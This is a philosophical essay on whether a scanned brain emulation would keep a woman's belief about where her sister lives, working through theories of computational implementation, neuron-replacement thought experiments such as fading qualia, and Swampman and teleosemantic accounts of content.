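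The conditions get harder to meet as the network grows. If a brain has 10¹¹ neurons, each either on or off, the number of joint states has about 30 billion digits. A system could still meet the conditions trivially if each of its parts stored a complete record of what every part had done. Chalmers calculates that such a system with three parts would triple in size at each step, so after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger. No actual object could do this. He thinks even an imaginary one shouldn't count, but he leaves open what further condition would exclude it.

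### Ordinary computers

A conventional computer could run the three-neuron network by storing three bits, one for each neuron, and updating them in rounds. The program also covers transitions that never happen. If a technician set the bits to any of the eight combinations, the program would compute the correct next state. The same is true of an emulated brain, as long as the program is accurate.

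The requirement for separate regions is harder to meet. Many computers use virtual memory, which puts data wherever there is room and records where each item is. The bit for neuron Y may move from one moment to the next, so no fixed region corresponds to Y. Chalmers raises this case himself and admits that his condition may be too strict. He suggests either relaxing it or first showing that the computer meets it for a more complicated automaton, one that includes the location records, and then showing mathematically how that automaton is related to the network. An ordinary computer running an emulation should pass under either suggestion, but under the strict wording it passes only if each simulated part keeps its own place in memory.

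Schweizer (2012), in *Physical Instantiation and the Propositional Attitudes*, argues that Chalmers's conditions also exclude genuine cases of computation. Someone who draws each stage of a program on paper is running it by hand, a textbook case of running a program, even though no drawing causes the next one, because the person's choice comes in between. But the later drawings still depend on the earlier ones through the person, who would have drawn something else if an earlier stage had been different. Schweizer also imagines that the man in the Chinese room follows each instruction only if a coin lands heads, and that it lands heads every time, so he completes the computation by luck. Schweizer distinguishes performing a computation once from fully realising a program, and a lucky run does only the first. An emulation needs more than that, since part of what makes the woman believe that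 her sister lives in Lisbon is how she would answer questions that nobody happens to ask.

Schweizer adds that no physical device can handle every possible input. A six-digit pocket calculator can't add a million to a million, and he thinks it is up to us whether such a device counts as running the program for addition. This is a fair point about abstract machines with unlimited memory, but it has less force against emulations, because a brain is finite. The three-neuron network has only eight transitions, and a computer can get all of them right.

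*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) poses a more serious challenge with a weaker claim than Putnam's. Over a limited period, every open system goes through the trace of an automaton, the series of states that the automaton actually enters. Suppose two systems go through the same states but would have behaved differently from each other in other circumstances. It is hard to see how states that neither system enters could make one of them conscious and the other not. *Multiple Realization and the Computational Mind* (Schweizer, 2011) agrees with Bishop about consciousness, but not about belief. Beliefs are largely dispositions, so what a system would have done is relevant to whether it has them.

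### One gate, two readings

Chalmers's conditions exclude the wall, because its molecules almost certainly lack the causal organisation of WordStar. Searle had already conceded that a tighter definition of computation could probably avoid the conclusion that everything runs every program. He thought this wouldn't help, because something would still be a symbol only if somebody treated it as one.

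Ned Block used a logic gate to show that a device can't be interpreted as computing just any function. Suppose a gate has two inputs and one output, each at either 4 or 7 volts, and the output is 7 volts if at least one input is, and 4 volts otherwise. An engineer who takes 7 volts to mean 1 has an OR gate, which outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. If she takes 4 volts to mean 1, the same device is an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. But she can't reinterpret it as an exclusive-OR gate, which outputs 1 only if exactly one input is 1. Block infers that calling the brain a particular kind of computer is a substantive claim. Schweizer draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that if a device has even two readings, there is no objective fact about which function it computes.

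Searle seems right that the gate's physics doesn't settle whether it computes OR or AND, and Chalmers seems right that it does settle which voltages produce which. Chalmers needs only this pattern of causes, and he accepts that one system can have several correct computational descriptions. Searle doesn't deny that such patterns exist, but he thinks they explain nothing beyond what the machine's physics already explains. If someone explains a computer's response to a keystroke by saying which text editor it was running, he thinks the explanation depends on what the programmer intended. This seems wrong, because the same key would have had the same effect if a power surge, rather than a programmer, had put the computer's memory into the same arrangement.

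So a functionalist who thinks belief is a pattern of causes can agree that people supply the 0s and 1s and still reject Searle's conclusion. Searle's remaining objection is that a pattern isn't enough for thought, which he had already argued with the water pipes.

But the gate raises a problem about meaning. The table of eight transitions doesn't specify whether X, Y and Z concern Lisbon, Oslo or the temperature of a room, and neither would a larger one. As *Metaphysics and Computational Cognitive Science* explains, Chalmers needs both the thesis that a computational description captures a system's causal organisation and the thesis that mental properties depend on that organisation. His answer to Putnam supports the first, which he calls "the easy half". He considers the second plausible but not obvious. Even if it is true, the organisation inside the computer may not be enough to make a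 thought be about Lisbon in particular.

Schweizer instead accepts that computation depends on an observer, but argues that a computational theory of belief could still be good science if it correctly predicted what people say and how their brains change. The theory would also have to fit the person's surroundings, so an ad hoc mapping onto a wall wouldn't qualify. He thinks no such theory could explain consciousness, because consciousness must depend on the intrinsic physical properties of whatever is conscious. On his view, the emulation could have a belief about Lisbon in much the same way as the woman does. But the computational structure behind her belief would then be a useful description of her brain and not an intrinsic fact about it, so it is hard to see how that structure could give her belief original intentionality.

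### Mechanisms and hardware

On the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account, computation doesn't need an observer. As Kanai and Ma (2026) summarise it in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, computing is something that certain mechanisms do with "vehicles", such as voltages. How the mechanism works determines which physical differences count as different vehicles. The vehicles are medium-independent, so the same computation could use voltages, water levels or cogs. Computing is then like pumping blood, which Searle agrees hearts do whatever anyone thinks about them. A laptop has a mechanism for processing strings of letters and a wall doesn't, however someone labels its molecules.

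Piccinini's account doesn't explain content and isn't meant to. It identifies vehicles without reference to what they mean, so a machine could compute with states that are about nothing. He also distinguishes processes that a computer can model from processes that are computations. If the brain turned out not to be a computing mechanism, the woman's emulation would be a computation that models a non-computational process.

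Supporters of integrated information theory (IIT), a theory of consciousness that Giulio Tononi and others developed, think the physical structure of the hardware matters too. On their theory, a system's consciousness depends on the causal power its physical parts have over one another, which can differ between two systems that compute the same thing. Kanai and Ma report that Graham Findlay and colleagues argued in 2024 that a stored-program computer, the ordinary kind that keeps its instructions in memory, could simulate another system's function perfectly without having the same experience.

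The three-neuron network gives a rough idea of why. In the network, X and Y act directly on Z. In the computer, their stored bits affect Z's only through the processor, which would work in much the same way if it were running a weather forecast. The hardware's causal structure is therefore quite unlike the network's. Chalmers can accept a chain of causes that passes through a processor, as long as the right states reliably follow one another. IIT's supporters instead analyse the physical units themselves. They also hold that a system is conscious at only one level of detail, the one at which its causal structure is most integrated. If that level is the computer's circuits, the simulated neurons have no consciousness of their own.

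The hardware argument is only as strong as IIT. It also concerns only experience, so even if it succeeds, the emulation might still have a belief about Lisbon without feeling anything. The argument does not show that only living tissue can be conscious, because under IIT a machine could be conscious if its physical parts affected one another as the brain's neurons do. The woman would then have a reason to care about the layout of her computer as well as the program it runs.

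### Simulating and instantiating

Philosophers and scientists still debate the claim that a computer can simulate a mind but cannot have one. Harnad's comparison of thinking with heating a house is an older version of this claim. In 2025 Anil Seth defended a version about consciousness, on which experience may need features of living things, such as metabolism. Kanai and Ma replied to such views in June 2026. They agree that calling something a brain simulation doesn't make it conscious, but argue that the label doesn't rule out consciousness either.

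Their test is stricter than Chalmers's in one respect. For a system to realise a computation intrinsically, its physical states must reliably match the computation's steps, and they must also be the system's own states rather than groupings that an observer has chosen. Interfering with any one of them must make a difference to what the system does.

They illustrate this with a device that has two on-off variables, x and y, and an on-off input, u. At each step x takes y's old value, and y comes on if exactly one of the old x and u was on. The output is always x. Three machines can produce the same outputs:

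- A machine with loops keeps x and y in two registers and updates them at every step.
- An unfolded circuit has no loops and uses new components for each step, up to a fixed number of steps.
- A lookup table stores the right output for every possible series of inputs.

Kanai and Ma's earlier theory classed such machines as equivalent if their outputs always matched. They now think this misses differences that may matter to consciousness. In the machine with registers, an experimenter can hold y on and watch how this affects every later step. Doing the same in the unfolded circuit would require holding a separate component at each step, and the table contains nothing that corresponds to y. The test also seems useful for belief. If someone changed the emulation's state about where her sister lives, it should also look up different flights and worry about different earthquakes, whereas a table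 of stored answers would have no such state to change.

Kanai and Ma then prove that if consciousness depends only on this intrinsic organisation, any system that realises a conscious brain's organisation is conscious in the same way. They admit that the proof follows almost immediately from their definitions. It is no evidence that consciousness depends only on organisation, but it makes clear that anyone who denies that an emulation is conscious needs to identify what it lacks. Seth proposes metabolism, and supporters of IIT propose the hardware's causal structure, though Kanai and Ma want an explanation of why living material in particular should be necessary.

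Kanai and Ma say that a stored-program computer "may or may not" pass their test, depending on how its hardware and the virtual system running on it are organised. Against IIT, they argue that treating the hardware's elements as the relevant units is itself an outsider's choice, since the system's own units might be combinations of those elements. They also allow that a system might be conscious at more than one grain, so simulated neurons could support experience whatever is true of the circuits underneath. But unlike IIT, they have no rule so far for choosing the grain, and until they find one, it will often be unclear which of a computer's states count as its own.

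## A brain replaced cell by cell with chips

People's judgments about whether water pipes or walls could have minds are unreliable because the cases are so odd. Pylyshyn (1980), in *The 'causal power' of machines*, his commentary on Searle's Chinese room, started instead with someone who certainly has a mind. He imagined replacing more and more of the cells in a speaker's brain with computer chips, each giving the same outputs for the same inputs as the cell it replaced. She would keep talking exactly as before, but if thought depends on what the brain is made of, as Pylyshyn took Searle to believe, she would "eventually stop meaning anything by it".

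The woman whose sister lives in Lisbon still says so after the last operation and still dials the right number, but on this view her sentence is no longer about her sister. Pylyshyn found this astonishing. Searle had compared thought with lactation, which also needs the right biology. Pylyshyn replied that milk is a substance with a chemical definition, whereas nobody expects a chemical test of brain tissue to detect intentionality. He also asked which level of the brain contains the right material. A single brain cell doesn't refer to Lisbon any more than a water pipe does, and whether Searle names neurons, protein molecules or atoms, someone could simulate that level in another material.

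Searle answered that Pylyshyn had misread him, since he had left open whether chips could support thought. He thought we could test whether doctors repairing a damaged brain could reproduce the electrochemical basis of thought in silicon. But the woman would talk and act the same either way, so it's hard to see what the test would be.

Pylyshyn himself thought that a symbol may refer because of its role in a system and its causal connections to the world. People can interpret the states of an isolated computer in many ways, but in far fewer once the machine senses and interacts with its surroundings. Searle objected that a causal link adds no meaning if the thinker doesn't know about it. Even if egg foo yung caused the man in the Chinese room to receive the symbol for egg foo yung, the symbol would mean nothing to him. Unlike the man, the woman knew which city she meant before the first operation,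 so Searle would have to say that the chips took this knowledge away.

### The surgery and its outcomes

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed such an operation in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. His motive, according to *After Life* (1989), an article adapted from the book, was that he didn't want to spend a long life hearing superintelligent machines explain their discoveries in baby talk. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, he says he regards the idea as a real and desirable prospect, though readers may treat it as a thought experiment.

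*Uploading by the Moravec Procedure* summarises a procedure in which the patient stays awake while a robot surgeon with billions of tiny fingers exposes a layer of brain cells and records their activity. A computer then simulates this activity. The surgeon removes the cells, connects the remaining tissue to the simulation and repeats the process layer by layer until the skull is empty. Moravec's patient ends up as a program on a computer, whereas Pylyshyn's speaker has a chip in place of each cell.

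Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed suggests that he would have accepted a fairly loose match. He allowed 100 computer instructions for each signal leaving the retina. A million output cells sending ten signals a second would then require a billion instructions per second, and he multiplied this by 10,000 for the whole brain. His estimate is based on programs that detect the same spots, lines and movements as the retina. Copying every cell along the way could take far more computing power. A simulation that matched only the outputs of each brain region might not preserve the inner steps that functionalists care about.

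Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, published in 1992, tells a grimmer version of the story. A patient is going blind, and doctors restore his sight with silicon chips in his visual cortex. His brain keeps deteriorating, so they keep adding chips until he can hear them rattle when he shakes his head. Searle describes three possible outcomes:

- The patient's thoughts, memories and experiences continue as before.
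- His experience shrinks to nothing while his behaviour stays the same. Partway through, he wants to cry out that he is blind, but hears his own voice say that it sees a red object.
- His experience continues, but he gradually loses the ability to act. He hears the doctors say that he is brain dead and can't correct them.

Searle accepts the first outcome as a logical possibility but thinks it "empirically absurd" to suppose that silicon could duplicate all the causal powers of neurons. He presents this as an empirical claim, not something he can prove by reflection. In 1990 he had left open whether silicon could duplicate those powers.

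Searle concludes from the three outcomes that behaviour, functional role and causal relations are irrelevant to the existence of conscious states. The cases support this for behaviour, since a paralysed person can be fully conscious, as patients with Guillain-Barré syndrome show. But they don't support it for functional role. In the paralysis case, the chips fail to do what the neurons did. In the case of fading experience, he specifies only that the chips duplicate the inputs and outputs of the nervous system as a whole, which leaves open whether the inner organisation is the same.

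### Fading and dancing qualia

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) argues that any system with the same inner organisation as a conscious person, in enough detail to determine its behavioural dispositions, has the same experiences. (Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how a headache feels.) He claims that this holds under the actual laws of nature, but accepts that a silicon copy without experience involves no contradiction.

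The fading qualia argument concerns whether such a copy would have any experience at all:

1. Suppose a silicon copy with a person's organisation has no experience.
2. Surgeons could turn the person's brain into that copy by replacing a few neurons at a time, without changing its organisation.
3. During the series, experience would either stop suddenly or fade.
4. A sudden stop is implausible, because swapping one neuron, or even a few molecules, would switch a whole field of experience on and off.
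5. Fading is implausible, because a rational and conscious person would be wrong about nearly everything he was experiencing.
6. So the silicon copy probably does have experience.

Chalmers imagines Joe, a man halfway through the series, at a basketball game. Joe talks about the players' bright red and yellow uniforms, but he sees only pale pink and murky brown. He complains of a throbbing headache but feels only a slight twinge. People do make mistakes about their experience, such as blind patients who insist that they can see, but Chalmers attributes these mistakes to impaired reasoning, and Joe reasons as well as he ever did.

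This leaves open whether the silicon copy's experiences are the same as the person's, since the copy might see blue where the person sees red. The dancing qualia argument addresses this:

1. Suppose the copy's experiences are noticeably different from the person's.
2. Then two stages in the series differ in no more than a tenth of the brain, yet have noticeably different experiences.
3. Surgeons could install the chips that make this difference as a backup circuit beside the person's own neurons, with a switch between the two.
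4. Flipping the switch back and forth would make an apple look red, then blue, then red again.
5. The brain's organisation would stay the same, so the person wouldn't notice, even while staring at the apple.
6. It is very implausible that anyone could miss such a change, so the copy's experiences are probably the same.

Chalmers limited the swap to a tenth of the brain because replacing half at once might create a new person, who would have no earlier experience to compare. He admits that the argument doesn't exclude differences too slight to notice. It also doesn't exclude differences that depend on a person's history, because flipping a switch can't change the past. He thinks it far-fetched that remote history could affect present experience without leaving a trace in the brain. But many philosophers accept that history can affect mental content in roughly this way, so the gap is more serious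 for content.

### Can Joe be wrong?

Joe's mistakes are a problem only if he is still making judgements. Chalmers says that Joe judges his experience to be vivid "on a functional construal of judgment", meaning that a state counts as that judgement because of the role it plays. In both arguments, the person's judgements are held fixed in this way, and the question is what happens to experience. This is reasonable against someone who doubts only that silicon can have experience, but Searle and Pylyshyn were arguing about meaning, and against them it assumes much of what is in dispute.

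If meaning disappears along with the neurons, Joe only partly expresses a judgement when he says "bright red", and someone who expresses no judgement can't be mistaken. Chalmers himself allows that a system with no experience at all might talk as Joe does without absurdity, because there would be nobody there to be wrong. Someone who thinks that content and experience depend on each other can say that Joe is partway to being such a system.

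Chalmers has a better argument against Searle's example of the patient who silently realises that he is going blind. This realisation would be a new belief, and Chalmers thinks nothing in the brain could support it. The remaining neurons are doing what they did when they helped support the old beliefs, and Searle would hardly attribute the new belief to the chips. The patient could therefore have the new belief only if his mind were separate from his brain. But losing a belief doesn't require forming a new one, so the argument doesn't show that the woman's old belief about her sister keeps its content.

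### Losing Lisbon by degrees

The following argument is a reconstruction. It applies the fading qualia argument to content, which Chalmers doesn't do in this form:

1. Suppose a brain of chips with the same organisation as the woman's has no belief about where her sister lives.
2. Surgeons could turn her brain into that one by small replacements, without changing how its parts interact or how she deals with her sister.
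3. During the series, her belief would lose its content either suddenly or by degrees.
4. It is implausible that a single chip could remove the content.
5. It is implausible that a belief could lose its content by degrees while working exactly as before.
6. So the brain of chips probably has the belief.

One experience of red can be fainter than another, but it is hard to say what a fainter belief about Lisbon would be. It can't be a less confident belief, because confidence affects what people say and how they bet, and the woman's behaviour doesn't change. In some ordinary cases, it's unclear whether someone has a belief. A small child may repeat that her aunt lives in Lisbon without knowing whether Lisbon is a city or a house. A man with dementia may keep saying the name of a town after forgetting everything else about it. But neither could answer many further questions, while the woman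 can answer all the ones she could before. Chalmers makes a similar point about falling asleep, where experience does fade but so does the ability to respond.

Perhaps her beliefs would lose their content one at a time, as the surgeons replaced the cells that stored them. Suppose her belief that her sister lives in Lisbon now depends on chips, while her belief that Lisbon is in Portugal still depends on neurons. She infers that her sister lives in Portugal. On this view, the first belief is no longer about anything, yet she draws the inference as easily as before and her conclusion is true. This is possible, since people can reach true conclusions by reciting formulas they don't understand. But it would be strange if she couldn't find any difference between the premise she understands and the one she doesn't.

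It is less clear that she would be mistaken about herself. To be wrong in the way Joe is, she would have to think "I believe that my sister lives in Lisbon" when she no longer believes it. But she can think this only if she can still think about her sister and Lisbon, so some of the content must have survived. If none of it has survived, her sentence about her belief has no content either, and she hasn't made a mistake. At most, she could be wrong about whether she believes that her sister lives in Lisbon or merely has the thought. She might therefore lose the content without noticing and without being irrational.

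So the intermediate stages are harder to describe for content than for experience, but they don't involve anything as implausible as Joe's errors. The fifth premise therefore needs other support, and the best candidate is the use of belief to explain behaviour. In Pylyshyn's example, a person runs out of a building because he believes it is on fire. Similarly, the woman looks up flights to Lisbon because she believes that her sister lives there. If that explanation was true before the operations, and her brain still goes through matching steps, it would be odd for the explanation to become false. A functionalist therefore has a good reason to accept the argument, but Searle never agreed that her belief consisted only of the matching steps.

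### Cut-offs, imperfect chips and small steps

Content might stop at a particular chip. Chalmers answers the same suggestion about experience by saying that small causes can have large effects in nature, but only by way of intermediate values, and that no known fundamental law contains a sudden break. A cut-off for content might not need such a break. One vote can turn a minority into a majority without any break in physical law, and one chip might similarly move a state out of the class of beliefs about Lisbon. But then the loss seems to be mostly a matter of classification. That wouldn't help Searle, who thinks that thought is a biological product as real as milk. If one chip stopped the brain from producing thought, he would have to explain why that chip mattered and the previous one didn't.

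It may also be impossible to make the chips. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, notes that Chalmers's principle is compatible with laws of nature under which only neurons, glia (the brain's other main cells) and similar materials can have the organisation that consciousness requires. Chalmers accepts this, because his principle applies only to systems with the right organisation, whether or not silicon can have it. That is a fair defence of the principle, but it doesn't show that uploading could preserve consciousness.

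The difficulty depends on how much the chips have to match. Chalmers gives the first chip tiny converters that receive and send electrical signals and chemical ions. Once surgeons have replaced two neighbouring neurons with chips, they replace the converters between them with a digital link. This might work if only the timing of the neurons' firing matters, but if thought also depends on chemicals that drift through the tissue and alter many cells at once, the links would have to carry those effects too. A sceptic can always ask for a closer match, but requiring the chips to match everything about a neuron rules out silicon by definition.

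Some critics compare the argument to the puzzle of the heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, but removing enough grains doesn't. Similarly, each chip might make no difference to the woman's belief even though a hundred billion chips together do. Chalmers answers that he allows for small steps adding up and accepts that experience might fade along a continuum, but he argues separately that the states in between, like Joe's, are implausible. The content version can give this answer only if its fifth premise is well supported. Otherwise "believes that her sister lives in Lisbon" could be vague, as "heap" is, with many unclear cases and no precise point at which it stops applying.

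Small errors could also add up in practice. If surgeons replaced 10¹¹ neurons and got one chip in a million wrong, the brain would have 100,000 faulty chips. The thought experiment excludes such errors by requiring every chip to match its neuron perfectly, but real surgeons couldn't achieve that.

### Asking the patient

In her 2019 book *Artificial You*, the philosopher Susan Schneider proposes a chip test, in which surgeons replace a part of the brain that supports conscious experience with chips and ask the patient whether anything is missing. If the patient reports a loss that no improvement to the chips can repair, this suggests that chips of that kind can't support consciousness. If she notices no change, this is some evidence that they can.

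David Udell and Eric Schwitzgebel object that the test has an "audience problem". The people who need it suspect that chips could reproduce what a brain does without producing experience, so they have the same reason to distrust a report that chips helped to produce. If the chips match the neurons perfectly, the patient will say that nothing has changed, whether or not her experience has changed. If she reports a loss, the chips have altered what she says, so they didn't match the neurons perfectly.

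Chalmers had already said that there is no point in flipping the switch between neurons and chips, because he knows that he would report a constant red. He also thinks that such a report would be hard to dispute as evidence. These claims are difficult to reconcile, since he can't use a report that he would give in either case to learn which case he is in. The test would be even worse for content, because when the woman says that she still means Lisbon by "Lisbon", she answers in words whose meaning is in doubt.

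### From chips to a scanned brain

Even if a woman's mind survives the gradual replacement of her neurons with chips, it might not survive emulation. The chips give her a separate working part for each original neuron, but most computers would run her emulation on shared processors. Chalmers extends his argument to cover this by imagining that surgeons replace neurons with tiny people who do the same work. These people gradually take over one another's jobs, keeping written records of the state of each part, until one of them does everything. The result resembles the Chinese room, and Chalmers thinks it would still have the original experiences as long as the records preserved the causal organisation.

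Each chip sends signals straight to its neighbours, as the neurons did, but after the jobs are merged every effect goes through one worker. Searle may have trouble objecting to this change. In 1980 he discussed a case of Haugeland's in which a coating stops a Chinese speaker's neurons from firing, and a demon who knows only English stimulates them as if they had fired normally. Searle agreed that she would still understand Chinese, because her neurons kept their causal powers and only needed some help. If an intermediary between neurons doesn't prevent understanding, he can't reject an emulation just because it has a processor between its simulated neurons, and would have to object to the simulated neurons themselves.

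In *Minds and Material Composition*, Blackmon (2010) takes the idea of an intermediary further. He supposes that a master computer fires every neuron at the right moment from a prearranged schedule, and that no neuron affects any other. The neurons still fire in the same pattern as in a normal brain. If that pattern is enough for experience, neurons scattered between Mars and Venus could jointly have an experience. If signals must also pass between the neurons, reconnecting them could suddenly make the person conscious, even though no neuron behaved differently. Blackmon finds both results hard to accept and suggests that the signals themselves, perhaps together with the neurons, have the experience.

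An emulation isn't much like Blackmon's scheduled brain, because a change to one simulated neuron changes what the others do next. Supporters of integrated information theory think it also matters how the hardware carries that influence, so they could still accept that the woman with chips has a mind but deny that her emulation does.

The two women also have different histories. The one with chips learned where her sister lives by hearing about the move to Lisbon. She has kept her body and gone on talking to her sister throughout the operations, so whatever tied her belief to Lisbon is still in place. The emulation's matching state came from microscope images of a dead brain, which was sliced for scanning without going through any half-replaced stages. If content depends only on how a brain's parts affect one another, these differences don't matter, because both procedures can end with the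 same organisation. But if content also depends on how a state came about, we can infer little about the scan from the chip case.

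## Swampman and the scanned brain

The woman believes that her sister lives in Lisbon because she heard about the move, but the emulation didn't exist at the time and so heard nothing. In *Knowing One's Own Mind*, a lecture published in 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson used a more extreme case to ask whether thought needs a history. He imagined standing in a swamp when lightning strikes a dead tree nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, seems to recognise Davidson's friends, moves into his house and appears to write philosophy articles, without anyone noticing anything wrong.

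Davidson still thought there was a difference. Swampman can't remember the house, because he has never been there. He can't mean "house" by the sound "house" either, because he didn't learn it in a setting that would give it any meaning. Davidson concluded that Swampman has no thoughts. In a footnote he added that an accidental or artificial object could think, but that Swampman first needs time to acquire a causal history with the things he would be thinking about.

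Ludwig (1996), in *Duplicating Thoughts*, accepts that Swampman remembers and recognises nothing, but denies that this shows anything about meaning. Someone can know what "house" means without remembering where he lives. If learning a word is just any causal process that leaves a person ready to use it, then Swampman learned his words when the lightning created him. Ludwig also supposes that he is a duplicate who came into existence after the first sentence of his paper was typed. He would be wrong to think that he had a wife, colleagues and a deadline, but it is easy to imagine him thinking so. Davidson therefore needs to explain why meaning should depend on the past, because his story alone doesn't show that it does.

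### A frog's fly detector

Teleosemantics offers such an account. On this view, a state represents what it has the biological or learned function of representing. Suppose a frog has nerve cells that fire when something small and dark moves past, and that this makes the frog snap. Kelly (2014), in *Saving Swampman's Mind*, sets out a version of the theory by the philosopher Fred Dretske, which applies to the frog as follows:

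1. In the places where frogs live, the cells' firing indicates flies, as smoke indicates fire. Indication can't be mistaken, because if something else causes the firing, the firing doesn't indicate a fly.
2. Frogs with these cells caught more flies and left more offspring. Frogs now have the cells because the cells indicated flies, and this gives the cells the function of indicating flies.
3. Anything with a function can fail to perform it. If a child rolls a lead pellet past the frog and the cells fire, they misrepresent the pellet as a fly.

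A weakness of the second step is that the cells also indicated small dark moving things. If that is their function, they made no mistake about the pellet. Kelly describes the same problem with one of Dretske's own examples, a bacterium whose tiny internal magnets lead it to the low-oxygen water where it thrives. The magnets might represent the low-oxygen water, the magnetic field or the direction of the pole.

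Ruth Millikan, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, avoids this by starting with what the rest of the animal does with the signal. *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, a set of lecture notes, explains that she thinks a representation gets its content from how it is used, not from how it arises. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when there was food in front of them, so the signal means that food is there. It can mean this even if it is usually wrong. In *Explanation in Biopsychology*, Millikan points out that predators typically fail many times for every meal they catch.

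A frog assembled by lightning would also snap at flies, but its cells wouldn't be there because of anything earlier cells did. On both versions of the theory, the cells would have no function and so couldn't represent a fly correctly or incorrectly. Dretske made a similar point about a car that materialises in a scrapyard. Its fuel gauge may move with the level of petrol, but nobody designed it to show that level, so a stuck needle wouldn't misrepresent anything.

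Evolution never selected a brain state for being about Lisbon. Millikan deals with such cases by distinguishing general functions from the specific functions they produce in particular circumstances. Ducklings have a mechanism whose general function is to record what their own mother looks like. In one duckling, its specific function is to record what one particular duck looks like, which may be a function nothing has had before. Similarly, people inherit general capacities for forming concepts and beliefs. Through the woman's experience with her sister, these capacities produced a state whose specific function is to guide what she does about her sister and Lisbon.

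### Can a scanner pass on a function?

Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, gives two ways for a thing to get a function. Roughly, they are:

- **Copying.** The thing is a copy of earlier things that performed the function, partly because of the features it has copied, and it exists because they performed it. A heart has the function of pumping blood in this way.
- **Production.** A device that has the function produced the thing, and such devices normally perform the function by producing things like it.

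An accidental double of a person meets neither condition. Millikan accepts that its heart wouldn't have the function of pumping blood, and that when it scratched an itch, the scratching would have no function either.

The emulation is a harder case because its organisation did not arise by accident. The reconstruction below applies Millikan's conditions to a brain scan, which she doesn't discuss in these works.

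For Millikan, copying requires that a different original would have led to a correspondingly different copy. A good scan meets this requirement. If the woman had believed that her sister lived in Oslo, the microscope would have recorded different synapses and the emulation would answer "Oslo" when asked where her sister lived. It shouldn't matter that a machine does the copying. In *The Language-Thought Partnership*, Millikan denies that all proper functions come from the selection of genes, and her 1989 definition also covers words and customs, which people copy from one another. The change of material shouldn't matter either. The copy has to share features that helped the original perform its function, and for a belief these presumably include its connections to other states. Even if brain chemistry also helped, the copy doesn't have to share every feature that did.

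It is less clear that the emulated state exists *because* the woman's belief served its function. A scanner would copy a tumour or a useless habit just as accurately. But if every parcel she posted to Lisbon had come back, she would have changed her mind before the scan, so the belief's success is part of the reason it was still there to copy. This reasoning applies to a belief she had relied on for years, but not to one she had formed an hour earlier and never used.

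The production condition might cover the unused belief. Millikan gives the example of a copying machine, whose general function is to match whatever somebody puts into it. Given a particular page, it has the specific function of reproducing that page's pattern, even if no copier has ever produced it before. A scanner given the woman's brain would likewise have the function of producing a match. But matching her belief isn't the same as guiding someone to Lisbon, and the emulated state would get that guiding function from the scanner only if guidance were part of what the scanner was for.

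This seems to make the engineers' purpose important. If they built the scanner so that people could go on living as emulations, the state's function is to guide the emulation. If they built it to study epilepsy, the state's function is to show researchers how her neurons behave. It would be strange if the same model had beliefs in one laboratory and none in the other. The state's content would also look derived, like that of a fuel gauge, which represents the petrol only because its designers gave it that function.

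However, a maker's purpose can add a function to a copy without removing the functions it inherits from the original. If a farmer clones a cow for its milk, the clone's heart still has the function of pumping blood. The epilepsy researchers' emulation would likewise keep any functions it inherited, whatever they wanted it for. This may even help explain how the unused belief could have content. On Millikan's account, its content depends on the systems that use it, and the emulation's systems for reasoning and planning are copies of systems with a long record of success.

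The effect of copying is less clear on Davidson's view, which relies on an individual's own past and not on evolution. If each object needs its own history, the emulation starts out like Swampman. If what matters is why a state is the way it is, the news about the sister's move is part of the history of the emulation's state too. Millikan's *On Swampkinds* (1996) gives the second reading some support. She says that a man who is good at mathematics today will probably still be good at it tomorrow, partly because he will be "a sort of copy" of himself today. If people keep their abilities and beliefs by a kind of copying, scanning is a more abrupt version of the same process.

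### Is Swampman a counterexample?

Many philosophers find it obvious that Swampman has thoughts, and conclude that teleosemantics is false. Millikan answers that she is trying to discover what functions are, not to describe how people use the word. People have mistaken fool's gold for gold, but that doesn't refute the chemistry of gold. In the real world, nothing as complicated as a human being has ever come about without the right history. People can therefore safely treat complex behaviour as a sign of purpose, even though, on her account, purpose itself depends on history.

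She also argues that Swampman doesn't belong to the kinds that psychology studies. A real kind, in her sense, is a group whose members are alike for a good reason, so that studying some of them teaches us about the others. Humans are alike because they copy their genes from earlier humans and because selection removes many harmful mutations. Swampman and Davidson are alike because they have the same inner structure, so a doctor could learn about Davidson by examining Swampman. But Swampman resembles humans in general only by coincidence. Millikan concludes that he isn't human and that his states aren't beliefs. On her view, nothing in him can malfunction either. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, imagines a double that appears while he is having a heart attack. The double clutches its chest too, but on this view nothing is wrong with it, because its heart was never supposed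 to do anything.

The emulation fits Millikan's account of kinds better than Swampman does. Matthen, in *Millikan's Historical Kinds*, quotes her as saying that copying produces the members of a biological kind "from one another or from the same models". Papineau (2002) gives the example of printed copies of Magna Carta, which resemble one another because they descend from one original. Similarly, someone could infer what the emulation believes from what the woman believed, and the inference would work because a scanner had copied her brain. The emulation wouldn't belong to the human species, since it wasn't born to human parents, but its states could still be beliefs. One difficulty is that Millikan also requires a kind's members to have arisen in response to the same historical environment, and the emulation meets this requirement only through the woman's brain.

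Anyone who denies that content depends on history needs another account of what makes a thought about one person and not another. One candidate is how the thinker is disposed to react to things. Millikan objects that Swampman might see the sister of Davidson's wife in the garden and mistake her for Davidson's wife. If one of Davidson's distant friends had a lookalike in Australia, Swampman would also take the lookalike for the friend if they met. These are mistakes only if some meetings are normal for Swampman and others are not, and he has no past that could settle which are. Ludwig notes that other philosophers appeal to the thinker's language community or present surroundings. On such views, a duplicate could have thoughts as soon as it exists.

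Critics can also make the objection with real animals, so nobody can dismiss it as fantasy. Some ancestor of the frog must have been the first to have a working fly detector, through a mutation. Its offspring inherited the detector and used it in the same way. According to teleosemantics, the offspring's detectors represented flies but the parent's didn't, because only the offspring had theirs as a result of earlier success. A defender can say that the parent's detector indicated flies without yet representing them. But the parent caught flies just as well, so it is hard to see what representation adds to the explanation of the offspring's success. If the defender is right, though, a copy can have content that the original lacked, so being a copy is no reason by itself for an emulation to have less content than the brain it came from.

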